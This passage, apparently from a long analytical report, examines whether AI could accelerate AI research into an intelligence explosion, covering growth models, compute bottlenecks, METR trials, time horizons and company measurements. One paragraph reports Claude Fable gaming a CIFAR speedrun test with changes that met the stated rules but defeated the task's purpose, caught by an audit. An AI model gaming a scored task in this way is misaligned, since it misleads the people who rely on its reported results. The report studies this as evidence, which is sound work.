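The equation reaches infinity after 7.7 doubling times, which nothing real can do. It gives this result because it keeps λ and β the same however good the software becomes and sets no minimum time for a doubling. If the first doubling takes six months, the sixth takes three months, about as long as one large training run takes today, and the 30th takes about three days. There must also be a best possible version of the software for a fixed stock of chips. Alan Chan and 21 co-authors therefore accept, in the paper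 that GovAI summarised, that r must eventually fall below 1. They also point out that some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers there are.

Ord calls the process this equation describes an "efficiency explosion", because *A* counts how many AI researchers the chips can run but not how intelligent each one is. He regards the model as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably choose the better mix of efficiency and intelligence improvements. The theory is incomplete because nobody knows how to convert a gain in intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers.

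### Estimates of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to estimate r from history. When progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that ideas were getting harder to find in every area they studied. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the economic policy organisation EIG, reports their finding that keeping Moore's law going takes 18 times as much research input as it did in 1971. Thorstad's objection that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones rests on this kind of evidence.

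The finding is less damaging to the idea of an explosion than it sounds. An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, doubles about 20 times over roughly four decades. Dividing 20 by four gives an r of about 5. Chip design did not explode, because people did the research and better chips did not produce more people. This figure is too high to compare with AI software, since Bloom and his colleagues measured research in dollars and so counted equipment as well as labour. But the chip example shows that ideas can become much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

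Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued similarly in a 2025 report for Forethought that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate software progress. This conclusion depends on automation because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the report's estimates imply no self-sustaining acceleration when better software does not also add to the research workforce.

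The estimates in the GovAI paper come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI. They measured research labour by the number of people publishing papers in a subfield, and progress by training efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to train a system to a given level. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last lies entirely above 1.

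These intervals don't account for several uncertainties that Chan and his co-authors discuss. Compute grew rapidly during the same years, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also improves large training runs much more than small ones. On a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower than the estimates. It could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run or by giving a model better tools. Counting authors can bias the estimates in either direction, depending on how broadly a subfield is defined.

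Ho and Whitfill's estimate of λ also looks suspicious. It averages 1.40 over the three subfields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. In the standard model, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. The estimate may be too high because growing compute contributed to the measured progress, or because the author counts missed some of the researchers.

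There is some evidence that λ is low for AI researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, looked at experiments in which many AI agents work on a problem in parallel. He found that extra agents help solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may level off. If β is 0.4, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers r from 1.5 to 0.75, enough to turn acceleration into slowdown. Naam acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than he would like. The experiments also test agents working together on a single problem, while a research company could give its agents thousands of separate ones.

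### How fast and how large an explosion could be

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. Chan and his co-authors based their estimate of a tenfold speed-up on Ho and Whitfill's averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, the speed-up passes tenfold within nine doublings, or about 17 months.

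This result depends heavily on the suspicious value of λ. If λ is 0.6 and β is reduced to keep r the same, a tenfold speed-up takes just over three years and about 20 doublings of the software, or a million-fold improvement, compared with less than 400-fold in the original calculation. An estimate of r alone is therefore little help in predicting whether years of progress would fit into months.

The calculation may also be too cautious because it starts from the current pace of progress, and full automation could itself cause a large jump. The GovAI paper estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, and the paper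 allows for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that the company would use all its capacity for research instead of serving customers.

Suppose that automation multiplies research labour by a thousand. With λ = 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 63 times faster, even if r is 0.75. It then slows, but after a thousand-fold improvement in software it would still be about 16 times faster than before automation. Years of progress could therefore fit into months without the self-sustaining acceleration in claim 2. However, this example extends the equation far beyond the data. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody has observed what a thousand-fold increase in researchers does to any field.

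Automation would probably not arrive all at once. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought modeled how fast and large a software intelligence explosion would be if AI did a growing share of the research alongside people. A gradual handover spreads the jump over a longer period, because some of the progress that the example places in the first months of full automation would happen earlier, while people were still doing part of the work.

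The size of an explosion also depends on how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. With r = 1.5 and room for ten more doublings, the explosion lasts 5.8 times as long as the first doubling. If the first doubling takes six months, progress that would have taken five years at the old pace takes just under three. If an initial jump cuts the first doubling to one month, the same progress takes less than six months.

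### Compute and data

The model so far includes only the thinking part of research, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training and running models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Automating research on a fixed stock of chips would add millions of researchers but no extra compute for experiments.

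Whether this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs complements if much more of one helps little without more of the other, and substitutes if either can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows an invented example of each case, with compute held fixed.

| Research labour | Progress if they are complements | Progress if they are substitutes |
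|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2,550 |

In the complements column, even an infinite workforce could at most double the speed of research, so there would be no explosion, however high the value of r calculated from labour alone.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which column AI research resembles. They pointed out that more labour can replace some experiments, because researchers with more time can design and choose them more carefully. To test how easily labour and compute can replace each other, they used changes in their relative prices. When compute becomes cheaper, a company that can easily use it in place of people will spend a larger share of its budget on compute, while a company that needs the two in nearly fixed proportions will spend a smaller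 share.

Their two specifications gave opposite answers because they measured compute differently. The first counted all experimental compute equally and suggested that labour and compute are substitutes. The second assumed that useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and suggested that labour and compute are complements. In figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute in notable training runs has grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010. Experimental compute has therefore become far more plentiful by the first measure but may have become scarcer by the second. Cunningham's group, which includes Whitfill and Wu, describes the findings as inconclusive.

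The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. But the benefits of some ideas appear only at large scale. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion, and companies would then build larger models.

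Compute could also limit the benefit of ideas that researchers have already found. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of a model's main training run has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If the best new algorithms only work well with more compute, a sudden improvement in algorithms would bring limited gains until companies had built more data centres. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing, and might find different ones if that growth stopped.

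Data is another constraint. According to a projection in the GovAI paper, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems more capable than themselves. Developers have recently avoided both problems in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt tasks, checking the answers automatically and training on the results. Much of AI research allows the same kind of checking, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs better. Biology often does not, because checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. A software intelligence explosion could therefore produce systems that are excellent at AI research but much less capable elsewhere.

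### Tasks that resist automation

The model also assumes that AI systems do all the research. *What if we could automate invention?* (New Things Under the Sun, 2022) explains work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on what happens if they cannot. Growth accelerates rapidly if invention is completely automated, but remains steady if people still have to do some sufficiently important part of it.

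This result assumes that the human share of the work stays fixed, but the share could keep shrinking. If it falls from a tenth to a twentieth and then a fortieth, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. But researchers lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow everything else.

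Uneven AI abilities could also produce a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where AI can improve only one of two necessary algorithms. If each uses half the compute, making the first infinitely efficient only halves the total compute needed. Progress would look like the start of an explosion until the second algorithm used most of the compute. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making existing models run faster. It may help less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

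### Training runs and generation time

Slow processes are the last of the four frictions in the GovAI paper, after diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, and tasks that are hard to automate. A company that needs three months to train a model cannot get a new generation every week, however many researchers it has. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch and can make training more efficient, but it is unclear how much either method can help.

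Toby Ord proved how much this matters for the claim that growth heads towards a vertical asymptote. The standard equation treats progress as continuous, like a bank account that earns interest at every instant. Real AI systems improve in steps, and Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that there is an asymptote only if two conditions hold:

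- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
- The gains in capability add up to more than any finite amount.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the first generation takes a year. If the following generations take a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit. A hundred generations take about 5.2 years and a million take about 14.4. There is no asymptote, even if every generation is a billion times more capable than the last. If the following generations instead take a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth of a year, and so on, infinitely many fit into about 1.64 years. In that case there is an asymptote, even if each generation adds only one point to the score.

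A minimum generation time rules out an asymptote but still allows extremely fast growth. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example, where the curve becomes vertical after four years, no doubling can take less than three months. The doublings take 24, 12 and 6 months, and then 3 months each. After four years, computers are 32 times faster instead of infinitely faster. After ten years, they are more than 500 million times faster.

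Ord expects a real explosion to have roughly this shape, with a plateau at the end. Progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. It would speed up while AI reduced the generation time, then settle into a much faster exponential once that time could fall no further. It would level off as the software approached its limits.

Ord's analysis also implies that a few years of data cannot confirm or exclude an asymptote without strong assumptions about the growth equation, because whether there is one depends on what happens indefinitely far into the future. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after might look like the approach to an asymptote, but if the pattern continued there would never be one. Ord suggests tracking generation times directly and requiring leading AI companies to report them.

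The choice of measure can also produce an infinity that means very little. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its accuracy reaches 100%. Ord warns that the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like the time between failures.

### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

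Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI research was to self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. They call acceleration self-sustaining if better AI would keep speeding up AI progress without more people, compute or other outside help. They multiplied three numbers, and a product greater than 1 means that acceleration is self-sustaining.

1. **The return to research.** This is r, with compute counted as part of research effort. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year.
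2. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the increase in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They had almost no direct evidence for it.
3. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They estimated it at 6.5, which means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

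The second number was unknown, so they calculated how large it would have to be, which was about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. They then compared this with the record of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

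Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, because it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity. Research effort also includes compute, not just productivity at human tasks. However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the latest models may have crossed the threshold even if the average is below it.

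The first number, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, is just as uncertain. One of the estimates that Cunningham's group lists has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculated. The loop would then already be self-sustaining. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months. The group's result suggests that the loop is within a factor of two or three of the threshold, either above or below it.

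Other sceptics think the gap is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on the figures that Cunningham and colleagues preferred. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also doubtful, according to the blog Noahpinion. They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded from it that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that an explosion is therefore less likely. This is a reason to lower one's estimate of r, but the history of computer chips shows that ideas can become harder to find without r falling below 1. The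 blog contrasts their work with a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The report attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

AI companies could narrow these disagreements with information they already have. The most useful figures would show how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, to test directly whether one can replace the other. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the compute.

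## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Growth models rely on assumptions about how much research AI systems can do. Controlled tests can measure this for particular tasks, so they provide evidence on claim 1, that AI speeds up AI research. Randomly assigning who may use AI on which task can also rule out other explanations for a difference in results, such as better engineers choosing to use AI more.

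The drawback is that the task has to suit the test, so researchers mostly pick tasks that are short, self-contained and easy to score. In a whole research programme, someone also has to decide which question to pursue, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an approach. An AI system could be excellent at short tasks and poor at making these decisions. This problem appeared early in tests of programming. One study reported a 56% speed-up when programmers used AI to write a basic web server, which resembles much of the code AI systems learn from, but tests on real projects gave a very different result.

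### Trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known of these trials in early 2025, with 16 developers of open-source software (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. Because the developers had defined their tasks before the toss, they could not make AI look useful by splitting one job into several.

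The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found that AI helped less where developers knew the code well and the project was large, and they warned against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects.

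The measured slowdown is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. It matters more today that, after many hours of using AI, the developers thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This is a reason to distrust any estimate of AI's benefits that relies on asking its users.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both confidence intervals include no effect.

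METR does not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Work time was also hard to measure, because some developers did unrelated work while AI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) were running.

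This selection can make the measured saving much smaller than the real one. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for five of them. The real saving is 25 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps four of those five tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5 hours out of 60, or about 8%.

The trial's data suggest a similar pattern. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, the tasks they had most reason to withhold. METR considers its own estimates a likely lower bound and very weak evidence about the size of the true effect. Even a perfect version of the trial would measure only the speed-up in maintaining existing software, which is one part of AI research.

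### How long a task can AI systems complete?

METR also tests AI systems working alone. It measures each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it, which METR records or estimates for a set of tasks, mostly in software. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each system's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

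Suppose a system has even odds of completing a four-hour task, and its odds halve whenever the task length doubles. It will complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, but its 80% time horizon is one hour. Neither number measures how long the system itself works, which may be a few minutes.

| AI model | Date | 50% time horizon |
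|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from the table METR published with *Time Horizon 1.1*, the current version of its task set, in January 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the last two and puts the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven. The exact values are less certain than the trend. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%.

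METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and the best systems now complete nearly everything in the expanded set too. On the invented curve above, a system with a 16-hour horizon would complete 67% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon would complete 80%. Given ten such tasks, the first system would complete about seven and the second about eight, a difference that could easily be luck.

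A system with a long time horizon can still fail at fairly short tasks. The GovAI paper notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. The time horizon is therefore good evidence that AI systems have become much better at well-defined technical work, but it cannot be converted directly into an estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

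### Making code faster and closing a gap

Some tests come closer to AI research itself. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

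Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and does not represent a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with each other is more informative because they all start from the same code. The human comparison covers at most one working day, so it does not show how far a person could get in a month.

Even a real 52-fold speedup in one activity might speed up a whole project much less, because the other steps would still take as long as before. If that activity took up half the project's time, the project would finish less than twice as fast.

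When tests are scored automatically, an AI system can sometimes raise its score by exploiting a gap in the rules. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable proposed five ways to speed up the training of a small image-recognition system. An audit separated legitimate improvements from changes that followed the stated rules but defeated the task's purpose. Such an audit is needed to interpret a reported speedup, which could come from either kind of change.

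Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which were teams of Claude agents, had more freedom. They worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A method's score is how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those are 60% and 80%, for example, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has closed half the gap.

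In results Anthropic published in April 2026, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people working normal hours would in a week. But they cost about $18,000 in total, or about $22 an hour, so a company could easily afford to run many more of them.

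The experiment shows that agents can conduct a long search for a better method when people have chosen the problem and the way to score results. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is a serious limit for claim 1, because a better method speeds up development of the next generation only if it works at full scale.

### Research questions without a fixed score

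Other researchers had tried to test open-ended work by submitting AI-written papers to blind peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough to be accepted at a conference workshop. But reviewers are inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

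Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, then asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents could not find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One question concerned the structure of the personas, or characters, that language models adopt, and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving an unfamiliar kind of data.

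Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, computing power for experiments, access to several AI reviewers and $3,000 to spend on AI use. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 (reject) and the paper on tables scored 1 (strong reject).

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

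The problems began when those hypotheses failed. Within fourteen hours, the agent working on tables had considered six approaches and dismissed them all on the basis of small tests. It spent the remaining 110 hours or so defending the conclusion that no useful detector of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

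The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, so a lack of criticism did not cause the weaknesses in their work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. They did not fake results, as far as Kirgis and colleagues could tell, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

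A second attempt at the question about tables, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, had similar problems. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. But it found and used a real dataset of the required kind, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. The core team also acknowledged that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to hand in a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. Nobody gave a human team the same question and six days, and the original authors had worked for much longer. The test therefore shows that these agents fell far short of conference standards, but not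 how much better people would have done under the same limits.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that extra time would not have helped the agents, because the graders objected to their choice of experiments and the agents left resources unused. This argument is persuasive for the models tested but is weaker evidence about newer ones. The group could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

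### Can AI systems practise research as they practise mathematics?

The agents in these tests did best when they had a score to improve. The main dispute over what the tests imply is whether being good at such tasks is enough to automate AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), argues that it largely is, and expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months.

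Patel points to mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel argues that AI systems overtake the best people within a few years wherever developers can check answers and give the systems thousands of rounds of practice. He believes AI research meets both conditions.

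Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI systems solved a famous problem without this ability, and he thinks the ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so a long list of proofs is worth less to them than a new theory. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and can use the change without understanding why it works. Patel cites a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas they already had, the kind of search AI systems excel at.

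Cindy Wu raised a different objection in a reply to Patel's essay, arguing that choosing a measure is most of the work because it has to capture a vague goal in a form that an AI system cannot game. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text kept out of its training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He added that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once, as the transformer did when it spread from translation to writing and images.

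Patel is right that much of AI research is easier to check than most science, but someone still has to choose the text for the model to predict and decide how much a better prediction matters. Checking can also take far more resources than verifying a formal proof, since results from small experiments may not hold for large models. The automated alignment researchers had a clear score and plenty of practice, but their method did not transfer cleanly.

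The shadow evaluations are only partial evidence against Patel. The agents received accurate criticism but could not use it well, so a judge was not enough within a single project. Patel's argument, however, is about training, where developers could use a reliable judge to reward good research decisions over thousands of projects. It is unknown whether today's AI reviewers are reliable enough for this, since they rejected two bad papers but might have rejected good ones too.

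Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly, using 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, about five months later, won 64%. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. Judgement is improving by this measure, but the 64% comes from cases selected because a person had gone wrong.

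Anthropic still sees a large gap between people and AI in choosing goals. It argues that this gap may matter less than it seems, because most AI progress comes from scaling systems up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI systems could greatly speed up research while people made the remaining decisions. That would be enough for claim 1, but full automation would require the systems to make those decisions too.

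### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Patel and his critics disagree about whether AI systems can direct research, so an experiment should vary who directs it. An AI company could take several dozen real research goals, each requiring a few months of work, and divide them at random into two groups. For the first group, people would choose the questions and decide which results to trust, and AI agents would do everything else. For the second, agents would make those decisions too. Both groups would have the same computing budget and deadline.

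Independent judges, without knowing who had directed each project, would then apply its method to a larger model than the teams had been able to train and score the result on tests neither group had seen. The projects directed by agents should do about as well as the others if Patel is right. If the critics are right, those projects should look good on the measures the agents chose but fall behind on the hidden tests.

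This design avoids METR's recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. To measure how much AI speeds up research overall, the company would need a third group working without it. METR suggests that shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would persuade more people to work without AI.

The full experiment would be expensive because it requires large training runs. A cheaper version could extend the shadow evaluations to dozens of papers, give human teams the same questions and limits as the agents, and hide from the graders which papers people wrote. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, but a human comparison would be more informative than either.

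*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* raises the more ambitious question of what would have happened if copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had replaced all of Anthropic's researchers and tried to build Mythos. A company could try this on a small scale by giving agents an older model and the computing budget its staff once had, then comparing the successor they build with the one people built. The agents would have to work without access to later research so that they couldn't copy the answer. Repeating the test with each new generation of agents would show whether better AI systems produce larger improvements, which is the evidence needed for claim 2.

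## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies can measure much of what controlled tests leave out, because their staff use AI every day to build the next system. But almost everyone at such a company changes how they work at the same time, so there is almost nobody still working the old way to compare them with. A count of what AI did last month therefore does not show how much slower the work would have gone without it.

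### What the companies count

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its shared software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure doesn't show who had the idea for the code or how long people spent checking it. A programmer who describes every function to Claude in detail and then corrects the results may save little time, even if Claude writes nearly all of the code.

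In September, Anthropic gave a broader figure in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this series, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

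If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend much of their time supervising.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed someone to intervene. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress"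 towards that target.

### From lines of code to research progress

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what this might mean for research. He started with a simple formula that economists often use for work requiring two inputs:

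**research output = (code)^½ × (everything else)^½**

The exponents are based on the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. If AI helps only with code, producing eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

A 2.8-fold gain in labour makes the company's research less than 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cited an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed depends on labour raised to the power of about 0.55 and compute raised to the power of about 0.45. With compute unchanged, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast.

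Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, provided researchers divide their time sensibly. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would stop writing code that nobody could use and spend that time on the other work. Code output could then at most double, however much AI sped up coding. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the extra code was worth having.

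Kwa's colleagues at METR thought he inferred too much from a single number. AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, one of those colleagues, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long, and that about half of what remains after correcting for length might have very little value. The table shows the results of Kwa's formula under both readings.

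| | All the extra code is useful | With Rush's discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code | 8 times | 2.7 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Pace of research | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

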